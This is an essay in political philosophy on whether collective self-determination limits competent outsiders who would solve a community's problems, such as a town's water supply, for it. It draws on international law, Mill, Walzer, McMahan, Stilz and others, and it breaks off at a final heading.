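# Collective self-determination as a limit on solving a community's problems from outside

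## The claim and the terms it needs

Collective self-determination is a group's shaping of its shared rules and institutions through its own decisions. Philosophers and international lawyers have discussed it mainly in connection with colonies, secession and war, where an outsider wants land, obedience or revenue from the people concerned. A different problem arises when the outsider wants only to help and would do the job well. Suppose that a town's wells have gone bad. The town council has a plan for piped water, but the work would take five years and the system would be mediocre, with low pressure on the hill and a few dry days every summer. An outside agency with its own engineers and money could build a better system in one year and run it afterwards for free. The example is deliberately one-sided, since the agency would do better on every measure of the water itself. Does the council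 still have a claim to do the work, or at least to decide about it?

The town is a *community*, meaning any group with shared institutions through which it can make decisions. A village, an Indigenous people and the citizens of a state are all communities in this sense, but the passengers on a train are not, because they have no way to decide things together. The town decides through its council. For a water system, the council has to decide which district is connected first, what a cubic metre costs and whose field the reservoir floods. The residents exercise collective self-determination in making these choices. The agency would face the same choices however good its engineering, because some district has to be connected first.

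The agency is an *outside problem-solver*, an agent that acts on a community's problem without being answerable to that community's institutions. The definition depends little on where the agent comes from. A wealthy local family that digs wells as it pleases might well meet it, but a foreign engineer on the council's payroll does not, because the engineer is answerable to the council.

The council claims that it has *standing* and the agency does not. To have standing is to be recognised as the one entitled to decide or act on a matter. Standing and competence often belong to different people. A retired judge in the public gallery may see the right verdict before the jury does, but she has no standing to return it. If the council's standing over water gives the agency a reason to hold back, that reason is probably a *pro tanto limit*, a reason against acting that always counts but that other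 reasons can outweigh. If the wells carried cholera, the agency might be justified in building over the council's objection, but the objection would still count, and the agency would still owe the town an explanation and perhaps a date for handing the system over. A pro tanto limit therefore differs from an absolute prohibition, which would hold however many people fell ill, and from a rule of thumb, which would lapse as soon as it gave the wrong answer.

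If the agency goes ahead for the town's own good, the council will probably call it paternalist. *Paternalism* is substituting one's own judgment for another's, for their good, on a matter that is theirs to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines it more narrowly, as a state or an individual interfering with a person against that person's will and defending the interference by its benefit to the person. The first definition also covers communities, and agencies that never ask and so never meet a refusal. It does not cover an agency that rebuilds the town's drains to protect a village downstream, because that agency is not acting for the town's good, so the council would have to object on other grounds.

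The case for letting individuals decide for themselves does not extend easily to communities. According to another encyclopedia article, *Paternalism*, John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* that society has no right to intervene in matters that concern only a person and consenting others. A council's decision about water never meets that condition, because it also affects residents who voted against it. One of them could make the same complaint against the council that the council makes against the agency. Anyone who defends the town's claim therefore has to explain why a majority of neighbours may decide for the dissenter when a better-equipped outsider may not.

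### Four forms of outside action

Whether the town has a complaint at all depends on how the agency came to be digging there.

Suppose first that the council invited the agency, under a contract that the council can end. This is *help on request*, help that the community's own institutions asked for and can end. Even if the agency lays every metre of pipe, the council keeps its standing, because hiring somebody is one way of deciding. Residents may complain that the council chose badly or consulted nobody, but that is a complaint against the council. The council must, however, be able to end the arrangement in practice. If nobody in the town can run the pumps ten years later, the termination clause gives the council little real power, and the arrangement has gradually stopped being help on request without anyone deciding that it should.

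In an *offer*, the agency proposes help and the community can refuse without penalty. The council has little reason to object to having one more option. But "without penalty" is a demanding condition. If councillors suspect that refusing would lose the town the clinic that the same agency runs, the proposal is not an offer in this sense. A milder worry is that an offer can shift the council's priorities. The council might have put a road ahead of water, but it now spends its meetings on water because that is what the agency came to discuss.

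With *conditional help*, the agency builds only if the council adopts policies the agency has chosen, such as a meter in every house and a tariff that covers the full cost of supply. The council may still say no. The agency can also reply that it owes the town nothing and may attach terms to its own money. The town's complaint is now about leverage, since the agency uses the need for water to get pricing decisions the council would not otherwise have made. The strength of the complaint depends on how badly the town needs the water, whether anyone else would supply it, and what the condition is for. The complaint is weaker against a requirement to keep proper accounts, which protects the agency's money, than against a requirement to sell the municipal bus company, which does not.

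*Replacement* occurs when the outsider does the work or makes the decision in place of the community's institutions. The agency picks the districts, builds the system and sets a tariff. The council's complaint is then simply that nobody asked it. Replacement need not involve force. The agency might buy private land for the reservoir and sign up households one at a time, leaving no customers for the council's own plan by the time it comes to a vote. A critic will say that several thousand willing customers have not been wronged. The council's best answer is that each household could only take or leave a finished system. TheDECISIONS about the order of connection, the price and the site of the reservoir belonged to the residents together, and they never had the chance to make them.

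### Better results and the right to worse ones

The council's objection could rest on either of two claims. The *instrumental claim* is that communities usually solve their own problems better than outsiders do, and that local control is valuable for its results. There are good reasons to believe this. The council knows which landowner will never let a trench cross his orchard, and residents who dug the trenches may take better care of the pipes. But the claim is a generalisation about results, so how strongly it supports local control in a particular case depends on the results there, and in this example the agency's are stipulated to be better.

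An instrumentalist can answer by pointing to longer-term effects. A council that struggles through five years of laying pipes may learn enough to build a school, while a town learns nothing if an agency does everything for it. This may be true of many real projects, but it is still a prediction, and a capable enough agency could remove that advantage by training the council's staff during the work or by building the school too.

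The *non-instrumental claim* is that communities may solve their own problems even if they do it worse than outsiders would. Residents who hold it can accept every estimate about water pressure and dry days, and agree that poor water is bad, yet still object that the matter was theirs to decide. They can also accept outside help, since a council with the standing to decide can decide to hire the agency. To find out which of the two claims someone is relying on, one can assume that the outsider is fully competent and see whether the person still objects.

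Only the non-instrumental claim limits a helper that is more competent than the community and gives up nothing by helping, because only that claim applies even when the community would do the job less well. Most helpers have their own reasons to hold back, because they doubt that they understand the place or would rather use their money and staff elsewhere. This helper has neither reason. The instrumental claim doesn't supply one either, since it recommends restraint only where the community would do better. It may even support the agency's control. If good results justify control, then control should pass to whoever gets the best results, over water this year and over schools the next. Real agencies have limited budgets and knowledge and seldom fit this description, though an advanced AI system might.

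Acting on such a reason leaves particular people worse off. A mother whose child falls ill in the third year of the council's works suffers for the sake of an entitlement that belongs to the town, and she may fairly ask why the council's standing should count for more than her child's health. Sometimes it should not, so the claim is more plausible as a pro tanto limit. How much the limit weighs depends on how valuable self-rule is when its results are poor, a question Mill took up in an essay on whether outsiders should free a people from its rulers.

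### Self-determination in international law

International law recognises a claim like this for peoples and states, though not for town councils. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, one of the organisation's purposes is friendly relations among nations based on respect for the equal rights and self-determination of peoples. Article 2(7) bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures to keep the peace. But under Articles 55 and 56, member states also pledge joint and separate action towards higher standards of living and solutions to economic, social and health problems. The drafters evidently saw no contradiction, since Article 55 names both self-determination and these aims.

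The UN Charter left room for outsiders to govern a people until it was ready to govern itself. Chapter XI concerns territories whose peoples had "not yet attained a full measure of self-government". The states that administered them accepted a "sacred trust" to promote the inhabitants' well-being and to develop self-government in keeping with each people's stage of advancement. The UN General Assembly (1960) rejected this reasoning in its declaration on colonial independence. It stated that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext" for delaying independence. The vote was 89 to 0 with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*.

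Of the international texts on self-determination, General Assembly Resolution 1514 comes closest to the non-instrumental claim. Under it, inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence." But "pretext" could be read narrowly, as condemning only appeals to unreadiness made in bad faith. The resolution also concerns colonial rule, not aid, and under Article 10 of the Charter the Assembly's power on such questions is to make recommendations.

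Two United Nations treaties of 1966, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* and the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, made self-determination a treaty obligation. Under Article 1 of both, all peoples have the right to determine their political status freely and to pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. They may dispose of their natural wealth, subject to international law and to obligations arising from economic co-operation, and nobody may deprive a people of its own means of subsistence. States that join must promote the right as well as respect it. By June 2008, the economic covenant had 158 parties and the civil and political covenant had 161.

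The passage on the duty to promote self-determination is the important one for a would-be helper. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984), an interpretation by the expert body that monitors the civil covenant, extends that duty to peoples outside a state's own borders who cannot exercise self-determination or have lost the chance to. States should take positive action on their behalf, but must not interfere in other states' internal affairs in ways that harm self-determination. Both instructions appear in the same paragraph, which gives a government that wanted to fund the water system abroad no method for telling which one applies to its project.

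The United Nations *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) applies the same formula to Indigenous peoples in Articles 3 and 4, and adds a right to self-government in internal and local affairs, including the means to finance it. Article 23 is closer to the town's situation than anything in the covenants. It gives Indigenous peoples a right to be actively involved in determining the health, housing and other programmes that affect them and, "as far as possible", to administer these through their own institutions. The Declaration also gives them a right of access to outside financial and technical assistance, so self-government is not a reason to withhold help. Relocation may not take place without their consent, but for laws and development projects states must consult "in order to obtain" it, which is a weaker requirement on its face. The Declaration is an Assembly resolution,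 proclaimed as "a standard of achievement", and it binds states less firmly than the covenants do.

None of these texts contains a general rule for aid. Article 11 of the economic covenant refers to international co-operation "based on free consent" without specifying whose consent. If a national government invites the agency in and the town council objects, the council has little in the covenant to rely on, and the covenant contains no definition of a "people" under which the town would count as one.

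Outsiders are also largely free to attach conditions to their help. The leading judgment on intervention, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), arose from American support for the contras, an armed rebel force. The Court held that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system. It also held that humanitarian aid is not unlawful intervention if it keeps to the purposes of the Red Cross and goes to people without discrimination. The United States had also ended its economic aid to Nicaragua, opposed international loans to it, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not find that these measures broke the rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a bilateral treaty. If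 cutting off existing aid was not unlawful intervention there, it is hard to see how withholding new aid until a council adopts a tariff would be. That inference rests on one disputed case. Tesón (1987) argued that the Court's views on human rights, domestic jurisdiction and intervention were wrong in law.

The covenants also place their obligations on states, and private agencies and foundations are not parties to them. Nor are the covenants' provisions ranked for cases where they conflict. The economic covenant recognises both everyone's right to an adequate standard of living and every people's right to pursue its own development, but it contains no formula for weighing them when a government could deliver the first faster by overriding the second.

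## Mill and Walzer on why outsiders should not free a people

Philosophers who weigh a people's independence against its welfare often start from an essay John Stuart Mill published in 1859 on whether a free country may send its army to help another people overthrow a tyrant. Mill thought it usually should not. An invasion is very different from a dispute over wells, but Mill's liberator, like the agency, means well and offers something worth having that the people's own institutions have failed to supply.

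### Mill's argument from struggle

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, Mill asked whether a free country should join a people's fight against native rulers who rely only on native troops. As a general rule he answered no, because there is seldom any assurance that intervention would do the people good, even if it succeeded. His objection was about results; he did not think that the tyrant had a right to rule.

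Mill then considered the objection that people cannot learn the virtues of free citizens while they live as slaves, so somebody has to free them first. He agreed that this would settle the matter if intervention really gave people freedom, but he thought it gave them only the outward institutions. If a foreign army sets up a parliament and goes home, the new government will control the treasury and the soldiers. Sooner or later its leaders, or an ambitious general, will find the parliament inconvenient and try to seize power, and they might even keep the parliament and rule through it. Only citizens willing to take risks can stop them. If the citizens would not take those risks against the old tyrant, Mill saw no reason to expect them to do so against the next one, and he predicted that they would lose their freedom within a few years or months.

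In this argument, struggle both shows that a people is fit for popular government and helps make them fit. Mill held that the only test of their fitness is whether enough of them will "brave labour and danger" for popular government. People also grow attached to what they have fought for, and learn in a long contest to put their country's interest before their own. A capable helper has to know whether the evidence or the training matters more, because an outsider with good information about public feeling could do without the evidence, but no outsider can give a people the training by fighting for them. The hope that five years of laying pipes would teach a town council to build a school applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

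Mill's argument is too strong as a historical claim, because a people may want freedom badly and still lose to a better-armed force. West Germany is also an awkward case for him, since its democracy was established under foreign occupation and lasted. Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher who did more than anyone to revive Mill's essay, argued in *Arguing About War* that the occupiers were restoring a democracy that had ended only twelve years earlier, and that the old parties quickly re-formed. This reply explains the German case but weakens Mill's thesis, because it implies that earlier experience of self-government can prepare a people to keep its freedom, even if it did not defeat its own tyrant.

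Mill allowed several exceptions. A free country threatened by a coalition of despots may treat foreign liberals as allies, and if it wins a defensive war against a despot, it may refuse to make peace with him. Neighbouring states may impose a compromise on a civil war that neither side can win without terrible cruelty. In these cases the reasons for staying out still hold but are outweighed. When a foreign power is holding a people down, Mill thought these reasons no longer apply, because even the most freedom-loving people can lose to a much stronger state. The Hungarians seemed likely to beat Austria in 1849 until Russia sent troops. Mill thought Britain and France together should have warned Russia that they would fight on the Hungarian side.

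Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations and former adviser to the UN Secretary-General, drew the same distinction in a 2010 Carnegie Council interview, *Michael Doyle on Nonintervention and the Responsibility to Protect*. Outsiders override the rule against intervention when national security or human solidarity outweighs it, and they disregard it when the self-determination it protects is not at stake. An overridden rule behaves like a pro tanto limit, so the outsider still has something to answer for, whereas the people have no such complaint when the outsider may disregard the rule.

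### The peoples Mill excluded

Mill meant all this for "civilized peoples", and he had Christian Europe in mind. He held nearly the opposite view about those he called barbarians. They would not reciprocate, he claimed, so the ordinary rules between nations could not apply to them, and foreign conquest was likely to do them good. He thought they had no rights as a nation except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one as soon as possible. The UN General Assembly rejected this line of thought in 1960.

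Mill's main example was Oude, a kingdom in northern India that the East India Company had recently annexed. By his account, Britain had broken the military power of Indian princes and supplied them with British-controlled troops instead. Princes under British protection no longer had to fear their subjects, so many became oppressive or useless. Mill inferred that Britain was responsible for the misrule and had a duty to take over. One could equally infer that Britain should have withdrawn the troops and left the princes to face their subjects. That is much closer to his advice about Europe, which was that a government that needs foreign support against its own citizens ought not to exist.

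Mill was hardly a disinterested judge, since the East India Company had employed him until its nationalisation in 1858 (Beaumont 2024, *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*). Doyle (2009), in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention*, cites a history of the popular resistance to the new government in Oude in 1857 and 1858. The people who resisted seem to have been willing to brave danger, although they may have been fighting for an old dynasty rather than for free institutions. Doyle also cites the historian Jennifer Pitts, who points out that Mill put everything from nomadic tribes to bureaucratic empires into a single category, barbarism.

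Beaumont observes that Mill built the same exclusion into *On Liberty*, where the ban on coercing people for their own good protects only members of a civilised community. Walzer dropped the exclusion when he adopted Mill's argument about intervention, and the argument is probably better without it. If people become capable of self-government by struggling for it, those with the least practice need the struggle most, and a foreign despot is poorly suited to teach them. Mill could answer that in some societies a revolt would only replace one warlord with another, but he would then have to show this for each society instead of placing them all in a single category.

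### Walzer's presumption of fit

Walzer (2007) recalled in *Mill's “A few words on non-intervention”* that Mill's essay became a favourite text of the American movement against the Vietnam War in the 1960s. American leaders kept saying that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese, and the war's opponents took this claim seriously. Walzer reworked Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and defended his version against four critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He kept most of Mill's conclusions but based them on who was entitled to attempt a rescue rather than on whether it would work.

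Walzer describes a state as a union of a people and its government. Foreigners know little about the loyalties and resentments that hold this union together, so they must presume a "fit" between the two, meaning that the government reflects the people's own history and traditions, even if it is not democratic. Citizens need not presume this. They may judge their government illegitimate and rebel. They may also decide not to, because an uprising looks hopeless or because they are used to the regime, and a foreign liberator takes that decision away from them. A government can therefore lack legitimacy at home and still have standing against foreigners.

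Walzer's exceptions follow from his presumption that a government fits its people. Outsiders may help a nation in active revolt against a state dominated by others, since there is no such fit to respect. They may intervene in a civil war to balance a foreign power that has already intervened. They may also act against a government that massacres or enslaves its own people, and in 1980 Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers of people. Ordinary oppression does not justify intervention. Walzer conceded that most governments in history have been oppressive by democratic standards, but argued that their own people have not usually judged them by those standards.

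Walzer used the Nicaraguan revolution, which had just ended, to show what a rescuer might destroy. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in August and September 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. The philosopher David Luban, one of the four critics, thought that foreigners should have saved them from the first defeat. Walzer replied that between the two campaigns the rebels regrouped and negotiated a much broader alliance, and their new partners made them commit fairly explicitly to the kind of regime they would build. If foreigners had intervened in 1978, the intervening state and its favoured faction would have settled those terms instead. Walzer was writing too soon after the victory to know how well the commitments would hold. Even so, the example is more persuasive than the general presumption, because it identifies particular decisions that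 Nicaraguans would have lost the chance to make.

### The Swedish chemical

The presumption rests partly on foreigners' ignorance, so it looks weaker against a foreigner who knows the country well. Walzer's best-known thought experiment removes ignorance from the argument, along with force and cost. In it, Algerian revolutionaries take power promising a secular democracy with equal rights, but they create a military dictatorship and a religious republic that represses its opponents and returns women to their traditional subordination. The regime's popularity has never been tested in a free vote, but it has deep roots in Algerian history and religion. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if put in the water supply, would turn all Algerians, including their rulers, into Swedish-style social democrats. It would erase their old political and religious culture, leave them with no sense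 of loss, and give them the knowledge, ability and will to run a state that respected civil liberties and treated women as equals.

Walzer grants that Swedish social democracy is far better than the Algerian regime, but he is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He argues that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, even though no individual Algerian chose them from a range of alternatives, and that a foreigner's preference for something else cannot override that. He admits that it may seem paradoxical to give people a right to a state that violates their rights.

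None of Mill's worries about imposed freedom applies here. Nobody dies in the transition, and the new institutions won't collapse for lack of support, because the chemical makes citizens value them. The result is good and nobody suffers, yet most readers will probably still object. If they do, they hold some version of the non-instrumental claim.

It is less clear which version they hold. In Walzer's example, the Swedes bypass Algerian politics and also alter the minds of millions of people without asking them. Walzer wants the example to support what he calls communal integrity, so he needs the objection to be about politics. But suppose the Swedes dose a single hermit in the Sahara who takes no part in public life. His new opinions affect no institution, yet the Swedes have plainly wronged him, and we can explain why without a theory of communities. Or suppose the Algerians debate the matter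 freely and vote to put the chemical in their own water. The community could then hardly complain that Sweden had bypassed its politics, but those who voted against it could still complain, as the hermit could, that their minds were altered without their consent.

In the reverse thought experiment, the Swedes change the country's constitution without changing anyone's beliefs. They quietly bribe a few dozen officials, who peacefully put a Swedish constitution in place. Walzer would object to this too, since he says that his arguments rule out any external determination of a country's constitution. But millions of people would now be living under laws that offended their religion, and many would resist. Walzer could avoid these problems only by letting the chemical change what people believe, so his example cannot test the political objection by itself.

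The agency's water system is a fairer test, because the residents already want clean water and nobody's convictions change. Something still seems wrong if the agency never consults the town, but few people would be as certain of that as Walzer is about the chemical. Much of the force of Walzer's example therefore probably comes from the tampering with minds. The example still shows that a good and painless result is not enough to entitle an outsider to act, but it supports the town council less than it first appears to.

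If the Swedes dosed only the generals, who then called free elections, they would manipulate a handful of people and open politics to everybody else. It is unclear whether this would violate Algerian self-determination or restore it. Walzer says that his verdict would not change even if Algeria had a democratic or feminist movement, because foreigners cannot judge the strength of such movements or let them stand in for the whole people. An Algerian feminist might reply that the regime's politics were never among her values.

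### Who the collective self is

Luban, Charles Beitz, Gerald Doppelt and Richard Wasserstrom had made a similar complaint against Walzer. As he summarises them, they all held that he protected states at the expense of the individuals living in them. A state can be independent without its citizens being free. If a government already deprives its subjects of their rights, Wasserstrom asked, how could an attack aimed narrowly at that government deprive them further? Luban proposed to replace the presumption of fit with a test of basic rights, under which a war is just if it defends people's security or subsistence, whoever threatens them, and the harm it does is proportionate. Beitz argued that states had become too interdependent to be treated as relatively self-enclosed arenas of political development.

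Walzer replied to Luban that rights settle who has the authority to decide. An individual's rights keep well-meaning officials from running her life, and a community's rights do the same on a larger scale, whereas Luban's formula would in practice let foreign officials decide when other people's politics had failed. Walzer pointed out to Beitz how much colonial peoples valued their new independence and how far a local revolution could still change a country, as in Cuba and Iran. These replies are good reasons to distrust foreign officials, but they don't show that the subjects of a dictatorship exercise the authority Walzer wants to protect, because keeping foreigners out of a country ruled by a junta leaves the decisions with the junta.

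Doppelt had objected that one side may win a civil war through military strength alone. Walzer responded that even a junta needs some social support. Soldiers come from families and villages and will not fight for long for a regime that has no backing, he argued, so the outcome reflects local society in a way that a foreign army's victory cannot. McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, thought this gave too much credit to whoever happens to hold the weapons. In Bosnia the Serbs were a minority, but they had access to arms that the Yugoslav territorial army had left behind. That advantage had no more to do with self-determination than help from foreign troops would have.

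McMahan also examined the assumption, which Walzer and his critics had mostly not questioned, that there is a single "self" to be determined. Left-handed people have no claim to govern themselves as a group, and neither do the Swedes and the Japanese taken together. To have such a claim, a group needs the right kind of unity, which may come from a shared culture or commitment to certain political institutions, and its members must want to live together. The stronger these ties are, the more it matters that the group controls its own affairs.

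An oppressive government therefore cannot rule out intervention just by invoking its people's right to self-determination. When a government wrongs some of its citizens, McMahan argues, it is absurd to describe this as one self-determining unit harming itself. An individual's right to run her own life does not entitle her to injure others, and outsiders may stop a parent whose punishments become too harsh. Foreigners may still have good reasons to stay out, but a right that the victims supposedly share with their oppressors is not one of them. McMahan thinks the usual reason is proportionality, since a war tends to do more harm than the oppression it would end. That reason does not apply to outsiders who help peacefully, so his argument gives oppressive governments less protection against aid workers than against armies.

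In some cases intervention may even serve self-determination. McMahan imagines two peoples, the Alphas and the Betas, who live intermingled in one country and are at war for control of it. The Alphas mean to assimilate the Betas or reduce them to second-class citizens. The Betas would respect Alpha culture and even promote it. The Alphas, the Betas and the whole population could each claim self-determination. The whole population has the weakest claim, because its members don't identify with one another or wish to live together. If both peoples should govern themselves as far as possible, an outsider has a reason to help the Betas, since only a Beta victory would let both do so.

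A defender of Walzer can reply that the two peoples will have to share institutions after the war, so they should settle the terms themselves. McMahan accepts that this gives the combined population some claim, though a much weaker one. A more practical worry is that his outsider must now decide which groups count as the "selves" in self-determination, when the people concerned may be fighting over that very question. If the town council had refused for years to connect a poor district, the agency could supply that district against the council's wishes and still respect its residents. But an agency that wanted to build anyway could find a neglected district in almost any town, so it would need some sign that the residents agreed with it. The best sign would be a request from an organisation of their own.

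### What is left of Mill's reasons

Doyle agrees that Walzer's exceptions are too narrow, but he returns to Mill for how outsiders should judge the remaining cases. In *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* he emphasises that Mill's arguments both for and against intervention depend largely on consequences, and he asks for better criteria of when an intervention is likely to do more good than harm. To measure those consequences, he and Camille Strauss-Kahn later surveyed 334 major, overt interventions since 1815. Only 26 produced a government that was no worse than its predecessor on measures of democracy and civil liberties, according to Mawe's (2015) review of Doyle's book *The Question of Intervention*. Doyle puts the success rate at 12 percent, but 26 out of 334 is just under 8 percent, so his figure presumably refers to a smaller set of cases. Either rate is very low, given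 how little was required for success. But many states that invade their neighbours have no intention of freeing anybody, so the survey is better evidence about interventions in general than about what a sincere liberator could achieve.

Doyle also draws some indirect reasons against intervention from Mill, and some apply to a peaceful helper more than others. Outsiders struggle to understand another society, but this matters less as the helper learns more. People who expect a rescue may behave worse, and this worry is more serious when help is cheap, since a town that expects free pipes has little reason to save for its own. Interventions that begin well can also go bad, and an agency that stays to run the pumps will acquire interests of its own. But these are all predictions, and a particular helper might prove them wrong.

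In his interview with the Carnegie Council, Doyle described a case in which states held back although the consequences seemed to favour acting. When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, the government appeared unable to cope, and the French foreign minister asked whether the responsibility to protect applied. UN members had adopted that doctrine in 2005, and it allows the Security Council to authorise force against genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Many observers thought Nargis fell outside it because the government lacked capacity and was not harming its citizens on purpose. Aid eventually went in through neighbouring states, with the government's consent. Doyle says the doctrine is kept narrow because many developing countries suspect great powers of wanting to use it for imperial ends. That reason would carry much less weight against a helper whom everyone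 could trust. To justify asking such a helper to wait while people went without food or shelter, one would have to show that self-rule has value even when its results are worse.

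## Accounts of why self-rule matters when its results are worse

Several philosophers have tried to explain why self-rule would matter even if a helper proved all of Mill's and Doyle's predictions wrong. They wrote with colonies, secession and national elections in mind, and most of them did not consider a case as hard for their accounts as the agency that could fix a town's water. They disagree about what makes self-rule good, and therefore about how much the town's claim still counts when someone else would do better.

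### Belonging to a group

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, start from the claim that people do well when they succeed in worthwhile pursuits and relationships. People find these in a culture, which shapes the careers open to them and what husbands and wives expect of each other. Much of people's self-respect also depends on how others regard the groups they belong to. Margalit and Raz call a group that matters in both ways an *encompassing group*. Its culture covers most of life and shapes those who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members, though the group is too large for everyone to know each other, and they see membership as part of who they are. They belong by birth or slow assimilation, not by achievement. Nations, tribes and some religious groups qualify, but supporters of Tottenham's football club do not.

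If such a group decays, or its neighbours despise it, its members have fewer good options and less self-respect. Sometimes the group can prevent this only by governing itself. This is Margalit and Raz's whole case for self-government, so they give it only instrumental value. They considered a more ambitious argument, that members need to express their identity in politics and the group therefore needs its own state. They accepted that people should be able to fight politically for their group, but pointed out that they can do so in a state they share with others.

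Margalit and Raz would have little reason to want independence for a group if foreign administrators respected its language and customs, let its members take part in public life and ran the economy better than the group could. They soften this result by separating the question of whether self-government is good for a group from the question of who has the right to decide. The group has that right, and within certain limits its decision binds others even if it is mistaken, because members are the best judges of whether their group can flourish without independence. But they add that an impartial tribunal would be a "far superior solution" if anyone could enforce its rulings, and the group has the final say because no such tribunal exists.

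Accounts that value self-rule for its effect on wellbeing can best answer the competent outsider by appealing to people's feelings. Wellbeing depends partly on whether people feel at home in their surroundings or humiliated by them, and a group that wrongly believes itself persecuted can suffer many of the ills of real persecution. Residents may likewise feel that an outside agency has treated them as children, even if it supplies good water. This reply is sound, but it gives less protection against a tactful agency, which would cause much less offence. Maguire (2024) argues in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality* that co-nationals have a relationship that is valuable in itself, and that respect for people in such a relationship gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs, whether or not the interference offends them.

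Neither argument gives much support to an ordinary town whose residents share their culture with the rest of the country, though both would give more to an Indigenous people whose sacred valley the reservoir would flood. Margalit and Raz also set aside complaints that the World Bank or multinational companies violate self-determination, saying that their conclusions were relevant to such complaints but did not settle them.

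### Doing the job well enough

Altman and Wellman (2009), in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, argue that a legitimate state has a right to run its own affairs, and that this right does not weaken as outsiders become better at running them. On their view, a state is legitimate if it adequately protects its members' human rights and respects the rights of everyone else. By human rights they mean roughly the protections people need against the standard threats to a minimally decent life, such as torture or arbitrary imprisonment. The right to self-rule belongs to the state's members as a group. The members need not share a culture, and the state need not be a democracy.

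Altman and Wellman think only a group right can explain what is wrong with colonialism, or with annexing a legitimate state by force. They do not derive this right from individual consent, because hardly any citizens have consented to their state in a way that matters morally.

Altman and Wellman compare states with parents. Suppose that a couple are raising two children competently, but their neighbours know far more about education and would choose a better school. The neighbours may not overrule the parents. Altman and Wellman say the better school should not even count as a reason to do so, because interfering would wrong the parents, and that wrong rules out the usual balancing of pros and cons. They think outsiders should treat a legitimate state's decisions about its own affairs in the same way. On their view, states could keep their independence even if dismantling them all and dividing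 their powers among local, regional and global bodies had important advantages.

So if the town were a state and the council's own system were adequate, the agency could not cite better pressure or fewer dry days as reasons to override it. This protects the town more than a pro tanto limit would. But few communities would have this protection, since Altman and Wellman also conclude that most existing states have no right against armed intervention.

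Altman and Wellman value a group's autonomy, but they also believe that only the lives of individuals matter in the end. It is therefore unclear what the group's autonomy does for a resident who voted against the council's plan, since she does not become more autonomous when the council gets its way. They answer that an intruder wrongs the members, and that "the state" is not a further victim. Roughly, they think the members have together shown that they can do a hard job adequately, and an outsider who takes over treats this ability as worthless. This explains why a takeover insults the people who run the waterworks, but it explains less well why the takeover wrongs a resident who contributed only her taxes and would have preferred the agency. Laegaard, in *Territorial Rights, Political Association and Immigration*, finds a comparable gap in their defence of a state's right to control immigration,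 arguing that state legitimacy and freedom of political association fail to connect in the way they need.

### Makers and takers

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) examines what a citizen gets from having helped to make her institutions. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same vote as every French citizen. If the annexation still seems wrong, neither bad government nor the lack of a vote can explain why. A referendum across the combined territory would not help, because the French would easily outvote the Libyans. Ireland and Algeria were once in similar positions. Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922, and France gave Algerians full suffrage in the 1950s, but a great many people in both countries still wanted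 to leave.

Stilz argues that self-rule matters because people are both "takers" and "makers" of their institutions. As takers, they benefit from things like courts and pipes. As makers, they keep the institutions going by obeying laws, paying taxes and voting. If they do this willingly and as a joint effort, they can regard the state as their own creation, an attitude Stilz calls affirmation. A citizen with this attitude would mind if an equally good foreign state replaced her own. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to dealings with a life insurance company, and Stilz concedes that such a person would lose nothing if his state were replaced in this way. She thinks most people are different and gives an example from her own work. If a dean overruled her department's hiring decision, she would feel disrespected even if the dean imposed the candidate she preferred.

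For Stilz, affirmation counts only if it is genuine, so the state must first protect people's security, subsistence and freedom to form and voice opinions, though it need not be fully democratic. Walzer presumed a fit between a people and even a fairly oppressive government, but Stilz wants evidence of that fit from people who are free to dissent. If a colonial power protected basic rights and its departure would bring a repressive regime, she would let foreign rule continue provisionally, preferably under an impartial international institution, until the people could sustain just institutions themselves. Where these basic protections are in place, a persistently alienated group has a pro tanto claim to redraw political boundaries, and this can justify "at least moderate costs."

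A better-run alternative therefore defeats the community's claim to self-rule only when the community's own institutions fall below the minimum. Residents of the town who regard the council as theirs lose something if the agency makes it irrelevant, but perhaps very little if the agency only lays the pipes and the council still sets the tariff and chooses the route.

The political theorist David Miller objects that a test of subjective affirmation risks becoming voluntarism, the view that political authority depends on people's willingness to be under it. If a nation may leave a state it does not affirm, it is hard to see why a city or a street may not. Stilz replies that affirmation has to be widespread but not unanimous. She adds that everyone has a duty to support some minimally just state, since property and contract rights would be uncertain without one, and that a group that wants to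 leave needs a territory and representative institutions. These conditions rule out a lone anarchist's claim to leave but not a disaffected region's. Stilz intends this, because she thinks Scotland and Quebec may have claims of their own.

On Stilz's reply, the claim still depends on what people currently feel, and a patient outsider can change that. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Stilz thinks there was at first a case for restoring the monarchy, but that it lapsed once discrimination had eased and Hawaiians had voted overwhelmingly for statehood. Residents might likewise come to affirm an agency that took over their waterworks without asking, once it had run them well for thirty years.

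### Joint authorship

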